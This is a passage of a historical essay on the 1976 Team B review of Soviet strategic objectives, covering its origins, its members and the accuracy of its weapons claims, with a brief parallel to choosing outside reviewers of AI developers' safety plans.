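# The 1976 Team B exercise and how to choose reviewers of AI safety plans without stacking the panel

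## What was Team B, and why was it set up?

Team B was a panel of experts from outside the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) that spent the autumn of 1976 writing a rival to the US government's official account of Soviet nuclear strategy. Richard Pipes, a historian of Russia at Harvard, led it. The CIA gave the panel the government analysts' secret data and asked whether the same evidence would support a different view of Soviet aims. The panel concluded that those aims were more threatening than the official account suggested. The Senate Intelligence Committee later investigated and found that the panel's membership had predetermined the outcome.

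The exercise had three outside panels, called B Teams. Two worked on technical questions, Soviet air defences and the accuracy of Soviet missiles, and attracted little public notice. The name Team B came to mean the third, which dealt with Soviet strategic objectives. Team A was the group of government analysts writing the official estimate for 1976.

### The official estimates

A National Intelligence Estimate (NIE) is the joint written judgement of the US intelligence agencies on one subject. The dispute was over NIE 11-3/8, the yearly estimate of Soviet forces for intercontinental war. Pipes (1986) explained in *Team B* that analysts finished it towards the end of each year, in time for the new defence budget. Senator Gary Hart wrote that the estimate could affect tens of billions of dollars in defence spending (separate views printed with Senate Select Committee on Intelligence, *The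 National Intelligence Estimates A-B Team Episode Concerning Soviet Strategic Capability*, 1978).

The Director of Central Intelligence (DCI), who headed the CIA and the US intelligence agencies as a whole, issued the estimate, but several agencies drafted it. *Intelligence and the Experiment in Competitive Analysis*, a document collection from the State Department's Office of the Historian, lists the contributors to the 1974 edition as the CIA, the National Security Agency, the Atomic Energy Commission and the intelligence staffs of the State Department, the Defense Department and the armed services. The agency chiefs, meeting as the United States Intelligence Board, then concurred, except for the FBI and the Treasury, which abstained.

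Agencies could dissent from all or part of an estimate, and often did. Senator Malcolm Wallop, who defended Team B, complained that for years dissents had appeared only in "little footnotes", and that dissenters had only recently won the right to set out their views in parallel text. Hart thought the existing arrangement left plenty of room for disagreement, and pointed out that the Defense Department had more people on Team A than either the CIA or the State Department.

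A drafting rule that later caused trouble required the analysts to describe Soviet forces and leave out American ones. Comparing the two sides, which officials call a net assessment, was somebody else's job.

### Mutual assured destruction and détente

Mutual assured destruction (MAD) is the doctrine that neither superpower will attack if each can absorb a first strike and still devastate the attacker. Robert McNamara, Defense Secretary for most of the 1960s, held that after a Soviet surprise attack, the United States had to be able to kill between a fifth and a third of the Soviet population and destroy at least half of Soviet industry. Believers in MAD regarded weapons beyond that level as redundant and missile defences as dangerous, because a country that had such defences might be tempted to strike first.

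In the early 1970s, President Richard Nixon and Henry Kissinger pursued détente, a policy of easing tension with Moscow through negotiated agreements. Its main result in arms control was the 1972 SALT I agreement, which severely restricted missile defences and put five-year limits on offensive forces (Warnke, 2019, *The Wohlstetter-Warnke Debate in Foreign Policy*). The two governments were still negotiating its successor, SALT II, when Team B met.

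Both depended on a guess about Soviet thinking. If the Soviet leaders accepted MAD, they would probably stop building once they were sure they could retaliate, but if they believed a nuclear war could be won, they had good reason to continue. Soviet forces had grown so much since the mid-1960s that the question became whether Moscow sought "strategic parity or superiority", as the Office of the Historian's *Preface* to the government's documentary record of the period put it. In the 1974 NIE, the agencies judged that the Soviets probably wanted at least equality, and some advantage if they could get it.

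### Why critics distrusted the estimates

The best-known attack came from Albert Wohlstetter, a nuclear strategist. Many people then believed that Washington always exaggerated the Soviet threat. The belief dated from the "missile gap", a large Soviet lead in long-range missiles that Americans had feared around 1960 but that never appeared. In *Is There a Strategic Arms Race?*, Wohlstetter (1974) tested the belief against 51 official forecasts of how many missiles and bombers the Soviet Union would deploy. Most of the forecasts gave a range. The middle of the range was too high in only 2 of the 51 cases, and even the top was too high in only 9. For intercontinental missiles, the middle of the range averaged two thirds of what the Soviets built.

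Wohlstetter took those forecasts from the annual statements in which Defense Secretaries justified their budgets, although people often describe the article as if they came from the NIEs. He chose them partly because the Secretary had assured readers that the top of his range was above the highest figure in the intelligence estimates. If so, the NIEs must also have been too low, but that is an inference, and it applies only to the number of weapons. Team B would take up a separate question, the purpose of those weapons. Wohlstetter warned against swinging "from understatement to the opposite extreme". Paul C. Warnke, a former Defense Department official, did not dispute the figures in his reply the following year, but argued that a lead in numbers was not worth having.

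Critics also disputed the CIA's estimates of Soviet defence spending. The CIA had long put it at 6 to 8 percent of national product, then raised the figure to 11 to 13 percent. Pipes counts this revision among the things that had unsettled the CIA's critics by 1975, but that is too early for the published figure, which appeared in May 1976. People did already doubt the old figure. A Department of Defense (1975) paper called 10 to 20 percent much more likely, and Lieutenant General Daniel Graham, who was leaving the Defense Intelligence Agency and would later join Team B, told a congressional hearing that the share had been 15 percent all along.

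The new figure was also less alarming than it sounded. Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld told President Gerald Ford on the day it came out that the analysts had underestimated Soviet spending and overestimated Soviet efficiency, and that "it makes no difference in their force strength". The CIA had found that the known missiles cost the Soviet economy about twice as much as it had supposed, not that there were more of them. The higher cost could be a sign of Soviet determination or of Soviet waste, but Pipes took it to mean that the threat was much greater.

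### The board's proposal and Colby's resistance

The critics had an official base in the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board (PFIAB), a part-time group of outsiders who reviewed the agencies' work for the president. In 1975 its chairman was George Anderson, a retired admiral, and its members included the physicist Edward Teller, Edwin Land of Polaroid and the former Treasury Secretary George Shultz. Pipes, who approved of the board, wrote that it was weighted towards sceptics of arms controllers. Hart thought some members cared more about changing the estimates' conclusions than about improving their quality.

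On 8 August 1975 Anderson handed Ford a letter about the previous year's estimate. In *Letter to Mr. President from George W. Anderson Jr. Admiral USN (Ret.)*, Anderson (1975) called the estimate "seriously misleading" and complacent. He objected most to its judgement that the Soviets were extremely unlikely, over the next ten years, to be able to launch an attack that would prevent devastating American retaliation. He wrote that the agencies had stated this confidently on evidence that was "conflicting, often flimsy", and that they had averaged the best and worst cases for missile accuracy when the data could support either. He also complained that the estimate looked like a net assessment but lacked the detailed work that one needs.

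His main remedy was "competitive" analysis, in which separate groups would study the same critical question and the president would see both answers. He also suggested that the agencies themselves make their best case that the country faced a serious problem, and then their best case that it did not. The 1976 rules did not include this second suggestion.

Kissinger had told Ford that morning that the board was "overdoing the strategic estimate a bit", though he agreed that the estimates could be better. The White House staff drafted a directive for a trial on two technical subjects, anti-submarine warfare and missile accuracy, and asked the DCI, William Colby, for his comments. Colby replied on 21 November in a letter to Ford, which the agency chiefs had unanimously endorsed. His deputy, Carver, sent them the letter (Carver 1975, *DCI Comments on NSC Staff and PFIAB Proposals*).

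Colby doubted that a temporary group could produce a more thorough assessment than the agencies with their standing research programme. Such a group could write vivid scenarios of what the Soviets might do, but he argued that intelligence officers also had to say how likely each danger was and which capabilities the Soviets would probably not develop. He also thought the estimates were already being challenged. The Intelligence Board had just spent a full day on the evidence in seven critical areas, including adversary debate, and had met again three days later to go through the text page by page. He proposed that PFIAB read the new estimate before anyone decided on an experiment.

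### Bush accepts

This delayed the proposal by a few months. PFIAB's members read the 1975 estimate, found weaknesses in it too, and renewed their proposal in April 1976. By then George H. W. Bush had replaced Colby.

Bush also inherited an awkward review of the CIA's past record. According to Pipes, Colby had tried to appease the critics by having current and retired CIA staff review the agency's work on air defence, missile accuracy and strategic objectives. Lionel Olmer, then PFIAB's executive secretary, later recalled the result as so damning that Bush had no choice but to agree to the experiment. His account needs some discounting because he worked for the board that wanted the experiment. Still, the three B Teams were given the same three subjects as the review, which is a likely explanation of how strategic objectives got onto the list when the 1975 draft directive had not mentioned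 them. This was a large addition because judging Soviet objectives depends heavily on how one reads the motives of a closed government, whereas engineers can argue about a missile's accuracy from test data.

Election-year politics may have made it harder to refuse. Ronald Reagan was challenging Ford for the Republican nomination and accusing him of letting the country fall behind while he pursued détente. On 26 May, eight days after the new spending figures came out, Bush approved a draft of the ground rules with the handwritten note "let her fly!! OK."

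### The rules and the timetable

PFIAB's new chairman, Leo Cherne, listed twelve rules for the exercise in a letter to Bush, *Letter From the Chairman of the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board*. Each B Team would see everything the government had on its subject and work independently of Team A but on the same schedule. When the drafts were ready, the two sides would exchange them and meet to defend their use of the evidence. Cherne stressed that these meetings were not for "striking compromises or reaching consensus judgments". Both sides could then revise their drafts and comment in writing on each other's. The DCI would issue the official estimate as usual and send the B Teams' papers with it to selected readers. A panel of senior officials would then review the experiment.

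Team B first met on 25 August 1976, in Arlington, Virginia. Its members hoped to have a draft by 14 October but missed that date, and they exchanged papers with Team A towards the end of the month. On 5 November, ten weeks after Team B's first meeting, the two sides met at CIA headquarters to argue their cases. The head of Team A let his junior analysts open the argument against generals, former senior officials and professors, and by Pipes's account it went very badly for the analysts. The Senate committee, a less partial source, also faulted the agencies for the mismatch.

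Pipes and the head of Team A presented their findings to PFIAB on 2 December, fourteen weeks after the first meeting. The CIA's list of *Declassified National Intelligence Estimates on the Soviet Union and International Communism* dates Team B's report to 1 December and the official estimate to 21 December.

Everyone involved was supposed to keep the exercise secret, but the *Boston Globe* ran a short account of it on 20 October, which other papers ignored. The *New York Times* put the story on its front page on 26 December, less than four weeks before Jimmy Carter became president. Carter had promised to pursue SALT II and cut the defence budget, and many commentators concluded that Team B had been set up to constrain him. The leak may have been meant to do that, but the exercise itself hardly could have been, since PFIAB had proposed it fifteen months before Carter won the election.

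### Why the episode bears on AI

Companies that develop advanced artificial intelligence (AI) now face similar outside review. A developer's safety plan describes the dangers its models may pose and how the developer will keep them acceptable. Safety plans include safety frameworks, which are standing company policies, and safety cases, which are arguments that a particular system is safe enough to use. Like Team B, some outside reviewers of these plans get access to material that the public cannot check. The experts who might serve as reviewers disagree widely about the danger. Critics call those who put the risk of an AI catastrophe very high "alarmists" and those who put it very low "boosters". These are useful names for the two ends of the range, but they don't show that the people at either end are wrong. Choosing reviewers from only one end could decide the panel's verdict before anyone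 reads the plan.

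## What did Team B conclude, and how accurate was it?

Team B concluded that Soviet leaders wanted strategic superiority over the United States and thought they could fight and win a nuclear war. Most of its claims about particular weapons were wrong, and nearly all the errors exaggerated the Soviet threat. Team B was closer to the truth about the Soviet wish for superiority, although Soviet officials later gave a reason for it that Team B had rejected.

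### The main argument

*Soviet Strategic Objectives* (1976), which sets out Team B's full case, starts with the evidence that the government's analysts used. They learned a great deal about Soviet missiles from satellites and listening posts, but very little about Soviet motives. They needed some view of those motives to make sense of the missiles, and Team B argued that they had assumed Soviet motives matched American ones. It called this "mirror-imaging", which meant attributing to Soviet decision-makers the behaviour one would expect from their American counterparts in similar circumstances. According to Team B, Americans regarded nuclear war as mutual suicide, so the analysts assumed that the Soviets did too and wanted their missiles only as a deterrent.

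Team B gave more weight to "soft" evidence, such as Russian history, party ideology and what Soviet officers wrote for one another. It concluded that the Soviet Union sought "effective strategic superiority in all the branches of the military". It thought that if Soviet leaders could not get the means to win a nuclear war, they would settle for enough of an advantage to be less afraid than the Americans of using nuclear weapons first. It also concluded that their ultimate aim was world hegemony and that détente was one way of pursuing it. Team B expected stronger forces to make Soviet leaders bolder, though it did not predict a Soviet attack. It thought the threat might reach a first peak between 1980 and 1983.

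The Soviets had backed away from every direct confrontation with the United States, which was an obvious objection to Team B's view. Team B accepted this fact but attributed it to military weakness, and expected the Soviets to become less cautious as their military grew stronger. It read Soviet doctrine as giving the party a duty to act whenever the "correlation of forces", the Soviet term for the overall balance of political, economic and military power, was favourable.

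The panel hedged some of this. It wrote that the Soviets "may feel" that a war-winning capability was within their grasp, and it admitted that twelve weeks had been too short and that the report had flaws. It was much firmer about the Soviet drive for superiority, about which it saw "little reasonable doubt".

### Bombers, missiles, shelters and money

The middle of the report consists of ten papers on particular Soviet programmes, which are the easiest part to check. Raymond Garthoff, a former CIA analyst who later worked on the SALT talks, reviewed many of them. In *Estimating Soviet Military Intentions and Capabilities*, he judged that "virtually all" of Team B's criticisms of the official estimate had proved wrong. Anne Hessing Cahn, who wrote a book-length history of the episode, judged the weapons claims just as harshly.

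The Backfire was a new Soviet bomber. Officials in Washington disagreed about whether it threatened the United States or only Europe, China and ships at sea. In 1976 the Soviets had just over twenty at operational bases. Team B expected them to have built perhaps 500 by early 1984. By Garthoff's count, the Soviets acquired 235.

The agencies also disagreed about how far the Backfire could fly. Most gave it an unrefuelled radius of about 2,800 nautical miles, while a new CIA analysis suggested 1,850 to 2,100. Team B thought the difference hardly mattered, because the aircraft carried refuelling probes and two refuellings would give it intercontinental reach even on the CIA's estimate. It acknowledged that the Soviets had few tankers, seldom practised refuelling and flew the bomber on short missions, but argued that 500 Backfires, together with a smaller strike aircraft already in production,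 would be more than they needed for targets near their border. That argument failed because the production forecast behind it was wrong. The Soviets trained and deployed the Backfire for regional missions, as the CIA had expected.

The SS-20 was a two-stage missile meant for targets in Europe and Asia. It shared both stages with the SS-16, a three-stage missile that could reach the United States. Team B worried that in a crisis the Soviets could quickly add the third stage to their SS-20s and so acquire a large hidden intercontinental force. The conversion was technically feasible, and no US agency disputed that. But the Soviets never converted their SS-20s, and they never deployed the SS-16.

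Garthoff counts this as a plain error, which is a little harsh, because Team B was right to suspect larger ambitions for the SS-16. The official analysts had expected the programme to stay small. In *The Window of Vulnerability That Wasn't*, Podvig (2008) reported, from the papers of Vitalii Kataev, a senior Soviet adviser on the defence industry, that in the mid-1970s Moscow planned to deploy about 260 mobile SS-16s by 1985. Moscow dropped the plan because the missile was unsatisfactory, and agreed in the SALT II talks to eliminate the SS-16.

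On civil defence, Team B said that the official estimates had neglected a serious Soviet effort costing the equivalent of about a billion dollars a year. It was right that the programme was bigger than Washington had realised. The analysts reached the same conclusion in their December 1976 estimate, after a re-examination that they had begun before Team B criticised them. But Team B was wrong to think that the programme would work. The Soviets' stated goal was to keep casualties in a nuclear war below 10 million, and Team B saw no reason why they should not hold losses to an acceptable level. Garthoff reports that later CIA studies put immediate Soviet casualties at about 120 million with little or no preparation and 100 million with every urban shelter full. If the Soviets also evacuated their cities, the figure was still 40 million, including 15 million dead.

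Team B also denied that the needs of the civilian economy limited Soviet strategic forces, and did not expect them to in the foreseeable future. For several years the CIA's own figures seemed to support this, as they showed Soviet defence spending growing by 4 to 5 percent a year. In 1982, however, CIA analysts worked out that growth since 1976 had averaged only about 2 percent a year, and that spending on new weapons had hardly grown at all. Soviet leaders had slowed the build-up around the time Team B was describing it as relentless. Congress heard the new figures in 1983.

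Slower growth does not prove that the civilian economy caused it, and Team B had allowed for technical and production limits. But Podvig found that the Soviets chose their new missiles partly to save money on converting silos, and that the cost of conversion was apparently the main limit on how many they deployed.

Some of Garthoff's other examples are less clear-cut. He says Team B predicted a mobile missile defence system, which the Soviets never built, but Team B wrote that mobile components "could produce a significant ABM [anti-ballistic missile] capability". Much of the report consists of possibilities like this. They aren't strictly refuted by not happening, but it is still a poor sign that so many of the warnings came to nothing.

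### The anti-submarine passage

American missile submarines were the part of the US arsenal most likely to survive a surprise attack, because the Soviets could not find them in the open ocean. The official analysts wrote in 1975 that the Soviets had little chance of solving this problem within ten years. Team B disagreed, and argued as follows:

1. Neutralising these submarines was one of the Soviet Union's highest priorities.
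2. The Soviets had worked on the problem since the late 1950s. In the mid-1960s they made a major commitment to non-acoustic detection, which means finding submarines by something other than sound, such as magnetic effects or disturbances in the water.
3. They probably knew that they lagged behind in acoustic detection, which gave them a further reason to concentrate on other methods.
4. Their spending on this research had risen significantly over ten years.
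5. After so much effort, "the absence of a deployed system by this time is difficult to understand".
6. The Soviets might therefore have deployed some non-acoustic systems already, and might deploy more in the next few years.

The first four steps are ordinary reasoning from Soviet priorities and spending. In the fifth, Team B had to explain why nobody had seen a working system. The simplest explanation was that the research had not succeeded, but Team B suggested that the system existed and US intelligence had missed it. Finding such a system would have confirmed the threat, and under this reasoning finding nothing also pointed to a threat, so no observation could count against the claim.

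A small calculation shows the error in this reasoning. Suppose an analyst thinks there is a 20 percent chance that the Soviets have deployed a system, and a 50 percent chance that US intelligence would have spotted it if they had. If US intelligence finds nothing, the chance that the system exists falls to about 11 percent. If US intelligence had no hope of spotting the system, the chance stays at 20 percent. Finding nothing could raise it only if a sighting were less likely with a deployed system than without one.

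Team B had a reasonable point about the quality of the intelligence. It thought the agencies understood the technology poorly, and if so, their failure to find a system proved little. It concluded only that the probability of Soviet success was "not zero". It also called for a review by scientists "of indisputable neutrality as concerns the outcome", even though its own members had been picked for their darker view of Soviet aims.

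The threat to American missile submarines never appeared. Eleanor Chelimsky of the General Accounting Office, which audited the government for Congress, testified in the Senate Committee on Governmental Affairs' *Evaluation of the U.S. Strategic Nuclear Triad* (1994) that submerged submarines were even harder to detect than people generally understood. She knew of no current or long-term technology that would change this.

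Team B reasoned similarly elsewhere in the report. When Soviet officials told Westerners in private that they accepted deterrence, Team B assumed they were trying to influence foreign opinion. When Moscow accepted limits on its weapons, Team B thought Moscow had probably given up only what it would have given up anyway. Either explanation might have been correct in a given case. But combined with the argument about caution, they left almost no way for a Soviet government that really did accept deterrence to show it.

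### Missile accuracy

A separate B Team studied the accuracy of Soviet missiles. The usual measure is circular error probable (CEP), the radius of a circle around the target within which half of the warheads would land. Accuracy mattered because the United States kept its land-based missiles in hardened silos, which only a very close hit would destroy. Halving the CEP raises the chance of destroying a silo about as much as making the warhead eight times more powerful.

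In 1974 the Soviets began deploying missiles that carried several warheads, each aimed at a different target. US agencies estimated their CEP at about 470 metres. The accuracy panel challenged this figure, and after 1976 the official estimates generally assumed about 400 metres. According to the Soviet records that Podvig examined, the real figure was 650 to 700 metres. The agencies had already overestimated the missiles' accuracy, and the revision increased the error.

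The next error was more serious. In October 1977 the Soviets started testing improved versions of the same missiles, and US analysts credited the new versions with an accuracy that the Soviets did not reach until 1988, with newer missiles.

| Soviet missiles | US estimate of CEP | CEP in Soviet records |
|---|---|---|
| First generation with separately aimed warheads, deployed from 1974 | About 470 m, changed to about 400 m after 1976 | 650–700 m |
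| Improved versions, tested from October 1977 | 220–280 m | 350–430 m |

The Soviets tested the improved missiles over about 6,300 kilometres, but Soviet and American missile bases were 8,000 to 9,000 kilometres apart. Podvig did not have the data to correct the accuracy figures for this difference. Missiles usually become less accurate over longer distances, so a correction would probably make the American estimates look worse.

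These estimates contributed to the fear of a "window of vulnerability", a period in the early 1980s when a Soviet first strike might destroy nearly all of America's land-based missiles. In 1981 US analysts calculated that an attack with two warheads per silo could already destroy 75 to 80 percent of them, rising to about 90 percent by the middle of the decade. Podvig repeated the calculation with the Soviet figures and found that the Soviets had barely reached that level by 1991.

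The accuracy panel was only partly to blame. Podvig says that the change from 470 to 400 metres was minor in itself and mattered only in combination with other developments, including the misjudged tests. Garthoff attributes the overestimates of the late 1970s to the tests alone, which seemed to go better than the analysts had expected. In both accounts, the largest error came from the agencies' own interpretation of new data.

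### The official estimates' own errors

Team B's complaint about past estimates had a good deal of truth in it. Wohlstetter could only infer that the NIEs of the 1960s were too low, but the declassified figures that Garthoff collected confirm this for intercontinental missiles. In 1964 the analysts expected 400 to 700 launchers by mid-1970, and the Soviets had 1,371. In 1966 they expected 800 to 1,200 by mid-1976. The actual number was about 1,600, and it would presumably have been higher without the SALT I cap. Even the Air Force, usually the most pessimistic agency, had predicted no more than 900 for 1970.

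The analysts had assumed that the Soviets wanted a satisfactory deterrent and that a few hundred missiles would provide one. Team B saw this as mirror-imaging, but the label fits badly, because an analyst who assumed that Moscow would copy Washington would have made a better forecast. The United States also said it wanted to deter an attack, and it was building more than 1,000 intercontinental missiles. As Garthoff points out, this should have suggested that the Soviets would want a large force too.

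Mirror-imaging better explains the mistakes about regional forces. In 1960 the analysts thought the Soviets would need about 250 launchers for medium- and intermediate-range missiles, but the Soviets deployed 709. Americans worried mainly about weapons that could cross an ocean, whereas the Soviet Union had enemies and American bases close to its borders. Garthoff remarks that critics of mirror-imaging have not recognised this example, but Team B devoted a whole paper to the neglect of regional forces and called one passage in the 1969 estimate "unabashed mirror-imaging". However, it did not apply this lesson to the Backfire and the SS-20, where it overlooked the regional purpose and looked for an intercontinental one.

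By 1976 the worst of these underestimates were several years old, and Team B conceded that the analysts had taken a more realistic view over the previous two years. The analysts had also sometimes overestimated Soviet forces. In late 1957, as fears of a missile gap grew, they estimated that the Soviet Union might have up to 500 intercontinental missiles by mid-1961, when it actually had four.

The estimates that Anderson and Team B attacked as complacent were also too alarmist in one respect, so Team B was correcting for a bias that had already started to reverse. A 1989 CIA review cited by Garthoff found that every yearly estimate from 1974 to 1986 overstated how quickly the Soviets would modernise their strategic forces. In 1975, for example, the analysts expected the Soviets to replace 94 percent of their old heavy bombers within ten years, but the Soviets replaced about 15 percent.

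### Soviet aims

In his 1986 defence of Team B, Pipes complained that journalists and politicians had ignored the main question, whether the Soviet Union was really seeking nuclear superiority, and had asked instead about the panel's motives and the political effects of its report. He had a point, since a panel with strong opinions can still be right. His own evidence was mixed. He cited Soviet military journals, which were full of discussion about how to win wars, and the eleven new strategic systems that the Soviets had deployed in the 1970s, against one for the United States. He also pointed out that officials in the Carter and Reagan administrations had come to accept Team B's view, which showed that Team B had been persuasive but not that it was right.

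The size of the Soviet build-up was weak evidence that Moscow planned to win a nuclear war, because the United States had just completed a similar build-up. Garthoff calculated that the Soviets added 1,050 missile launchers and bombers between 1968 and 1972, and that the Americans had added 1,060 in the five years before that. The United States then stopped adding launchers and began putting more warheads on each missile. In 1980 it still had 9,200 strategic warheads to the Soviet Union's 6,000.

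Better evidence became available in the early 1990s, when a Pentagon contractor, the BDM Corporation, interviewed former senior Soviet defence officials. Andrew Marshall, who headed the Pentagon's office for comparing American and Soviet strength and had briefed Team B in 1976, sponsored the interviews. History News Network's *Previously Classified Interviews with Former Soviet Officials Reveal U.S. Strategic Intelligence Failure* reports that the interviewers found the Soviets had sought superiority, especially in numbers of intercontinental missiles, and had not ruled out striking first if they thought an attack was coming. Team B was right on both points.

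The interviewees also said they had been afraid. They thought the United States was trying to keep its lead, and virtually all of them had believed it was preparing a first strike. One general recalled a command exercise in 1972 at which Leonid Brezhnev, the Soviet leader, heard that an American attack would kill 80 million Soviet citizens. Brezhnev trembled when he had to push a button, and asked for assurance that it was only an exercise. Team B had played down this kind of fear, describing the Russian outlook as "confident and aggressive rather than anxious and defensive". The contractor's analysts concluded that Americans had overestimated Soviet aggressiveness and underestimated how strongly nuclear weapons deterred the Soviet leaders.

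Former officials have reasons to present their old government as defensive, so their testimony needs support from other sources. Marshall himself doubted their claim that the arms industry had done more than the military command to drive up the number of weapons. Podvig found some support for the officials' testimony in the Soviet documents. The Soviets put much of their effort into hardening silos, building mobile missiles and setting up early-warning systems, all of which help a country retaliate after an attack. They also considered guided warheads, which would have made their missiles far more accurate, but did not deploy them in that period. Team B had taken the hardening of command posts as proof that the Soviets were preparing to fight a nuclear war, but hardened posts would also be useful to a government that expected to be attacked. Podvig found nothing in the documents to suggest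 that the purpose of the Soviet programmes was a first strike, though he does not regard them as harmless.

The political scientist Richard Betts distinguishes how a state would fight a war from whether it wants one, and this distinction accounts for much of the disagreement. Soviet officers planned to take the offensive, strike early and win if they could, much as Team B said. But Team B moved too easily from military doctrine to political intention, because the officers' plans tell us little about whether Soviet political leaders wanted to start a war or were willing to run a high risk of one. The official analysts had made a similar distinction in February 1960, when they wrote that the Soviets would probably prefer not to start a general war even if they came to believe they could win it.

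Team B's forecast of Soviet behaviour was not very accurate either. One could see the 1979 invasion of Afghanistan as the start of the bolder policy it expected. But in 1981, in the middle of the period when Team B thought the threat might be greatest, Soviet intelligence went on alert for a surprise nuclear attack by the United States and its allies. The alarm peaked in late 1983. A few years later, Mikhail Gorbachev was making concessions to end the arms race.

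Team B still has defenders. In 2025 the National Institute for Public Policy, a defence research organisation in Virginia, republished parts of the report as *Intelligence Report of Team B*. In the introduction, the institute credits the panel with exposing mirror-imaging and other bad habits that still affect American intelligence. This defends Team B's method, but the excerpts omit all ten papers on particular programmes, so readers cannot see how the method worked in practice. The historian Derek Leebaert has argued that Team B was nearer the truth than the CIA about the Soviet economy. That is fair about the burden of military spending, which the CIA had put far too low for years, but it does not justify Team B's claim that the economy placed no limit on Soviet forces.

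### How far Team B changed the 1976 estimate

Pipes believed Team B had won the argument inside the government. He recalled that Team A's draft in late October differed little from earlier estimates, apart from a few cautionary remarks. When the two sides presented their findings to PFIAB, he listened "with mounting disbelief" to an official estimate that now matched Team B's findings on every essential point. Pipes suspected Bush had ordered the changes, but he had no direct evidence.

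The head of Team A disputed this account in a letter to *Commentary*, which had published Pipes's article. He wrote that the agencies had grown steadily more worried during the mid-1970s because Soviet programmes kept expanding despite détente, and that the Senate Intelligence Committee had also rejected the idea of a sudden reversal. He acknowledged that some changes in the 1976 estimate responded to valid points from the three B Teams, and he gave the teams some credit for later analysts' closer attention to Soviet military doctrine. But he denied that his team had simply adopted their views, some of which he called "quite extreme".

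Garthoff thinks Team B had little direct effect. In his view, it made the CIA's language about Soviet objectives more cautious and encouraged the agencies that already agreed with it, above all Air Force intelligence. Where later estimates of particular weapons moved towards Team B's position, he says they did so because of new evidence. Podvig thinks Team B had more influence on how the agencies judged Soviet intentions. He points to the next annual estimate, issued in February 1978, in which the agencies described a Soviet goal to "fight, survive, and win a nuclear war".

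The wording of the estimates fits a gradual change better than a sudden one. In 1974 the CIA's drafters doubted that Soviet leaders had firmly decided whether to accept parity or seek clear superiority. In December 1976 they wrote that the Soviets were striving for capabilities that would leave them better off than the United States if war came. This was a real shift, but it brought the main text close to what the military services had said in their 1974 dissents. The services then went further and described a Soviet drive for a dominant position in the world, while the State Department dissented in the opposite direction. Team B may well have hastened the shift, and if Pipes remembered the October draft correctly, some of it came after the two sides exchanged papers.

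The argument continued after the Team B exercise. Pipes wrote that the minority views which Team B supported had "emerged on top" within the agencies. Yet in March 1980 the CIA again described the United States and the Soviet Union as roughly equal and deterred by each other, in an estimate written largely by Stansfield Turner, Carter's Director of Central Intelligence. The Defense Intelligence Agency and the military services dissented. That December's estimate was issued with two sets of conclusions because the two camps could not agree on one.

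## How were the members chosen, and did the choice cause the errors?

Team B's organizers wanted members who already thought the Soviet threat was greater than the official estimates suggested, and Team B acknowledged this in its report. The selection probably made the panel's errors worse, but it is hard to say how much, because the panel's instructions pushed it in the same direction as its members' opinions and nobody put the same question to a panel with different opinions. The separate panel on missile accuracy worked much more smoothly with the government's analysts, yet the official figure moved further from the truth after its review.

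### From the advisory board to Pipes

PFIAB had made up its mind about the estimates before it proposed an outside review. Rovner's *Intelligence-Policy Relations and the Problem of Politicization* (2008) describes an alternative estimate that the board produced in June 1975, two months before Anderson's letter to Ford. The board warned that by 1977 "all three elements of our retaliatory triad" (American land-based missiles, bombers and submarines) "may have lost credibility". That September, two of Kissinger's aides called the proposal for an outside review "alarmist" and thought it would simply press a very conservative view on the agencies.

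According to Pipes, the CIA approached two other people about leading the panel on Soviet objectives before him. Kissinger refused to release one, a serving official, and the other declined for personal reasons. Bush then chose Pipes on the advice of his own intelligence staff, with the agreement of William Hyland, the deputy national security adviser. Pipes does not name the two earlier candidates, so we can't tell from his account whether either would have led the panel differently.

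Pipes was in London researching the Russian Civil War when the offer came in mid-July 1976. He was a historian with little political experience, but his criticism of détente had interested Senator Henry Jackson, a prominent opponent of the policy, and he had been a consultant to a strategic research centre in Washington since 1973. He worried that he knew too little about missile engineering. The head of the centre told him that people had analysed the subject in narrowly technical terms for too long, and that he could appoint missile specialists to the panel.

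Pipes thought it an advantage that he was an outsider "without a vested interest in the consensus". He was right that he lacked the conflict of interest an analyst has when reviewing his own work. But he had strong opinions about Soviet policy, and coming from outside the defence establishment did nothing to balance them.

### The ten members

The CIA gave Pipes a list of candidates, which he remembered as mostly military officers and defence scientists. He chose only two people from it. He believed that understanding Soviet weapons required understanding Soviet politics, so he looked beyond technical specialists and proposed nine people of his own. The CIA approved seven, rejected one for lack of a security clearance, and rejected the other without giving a reason.

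| Member | Background | Route to the panel |
|---|---|---|
| Richard Pipes | Historian of Russia at Harvard | Bush's choice as leader |
| John Vogt | Retired Air Force general, former commander in Europe | CIA list |
| Jasper Welch | Serving Air Force general and missile specialist | CIA list |
| Paul Nitze | Former Deputy Secretary of Defense | Pipes's nominee |
| Daniel Graham | Former head of the Defense Intelligence Agency | Pipes's nominee |
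| William Van Cleave | Professor of strategy, former member of the SALT I delegation | Pipes's nominee |
| Foy Kohler | Former ambassador to Moscow | Pipes's nominee |
| Paul Wolfowitz | Official at the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency | Pipes's nominee |
| Thomas Wolfe | Analyst at the RAND research institute, writer on Soviet military doctrine | Pipes's nominee |
| Seymour Weiss | Ambassador, former head of the State Department's political-military bureau | Pipes's nominee |

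Team B's members varied much less in their opinions than in their professions. They included diplomats, generals, academics and an arms-control official, so the panel would probably have met a rule requiring a mixture of professions or employers. But Team B wrote in the introduction to its report that its members had been "deliberately selected" from analysts known to take a "more somber view of the Soviet strategic threat" than the agencies' consensus. It added that they had made every effort to look at the evidence objectively.

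Several members' views were on record when the panel was chosen. Rovner notes that Nitze and Graham had published articles on the subject in the first half of 1976, and Wolfe had written a study of SALT the year before. Graham had also attacked the estimates while he was at the Defense Intelligence Agency, so he was reviewing a dispute he had taken part in. In the summer of 1976, Nitze was helping to found the Committee on the Present Danger, a private group that campaigned for a stronger defence and later against SALT II. Pipes joined its executive committee in early 1977.

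Pipes recalled heated exchanges among the members, above all over the report's general assessment of Soviet aims. For a while he expected to need separate majority and minority statements, but the panel kept editing until everyone could accept a single text. Readers therefore learned very little about where the members disagreed, even though supporters of the exercise complained that the official estimates hid dissent in footnotes.

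### Who controlled the search?

Pipes insisted that the CIA had searched for the members of all three B Teams, and said it was a common error to say that PFIAB had done so. He had never met anyone on the board before he joined Team B, and he later learned that its members had not heard of him. During the exercise he spoke to only one board member, Robert Galvin of Motorola, with the CIA's liaison officer in the room.

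The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence, however, found that PFIAB members "took an active role in the selection of team members". Rovner quotes Bush assuring the board's chairman that the panels would "conform closely to the Board members' suggestions".

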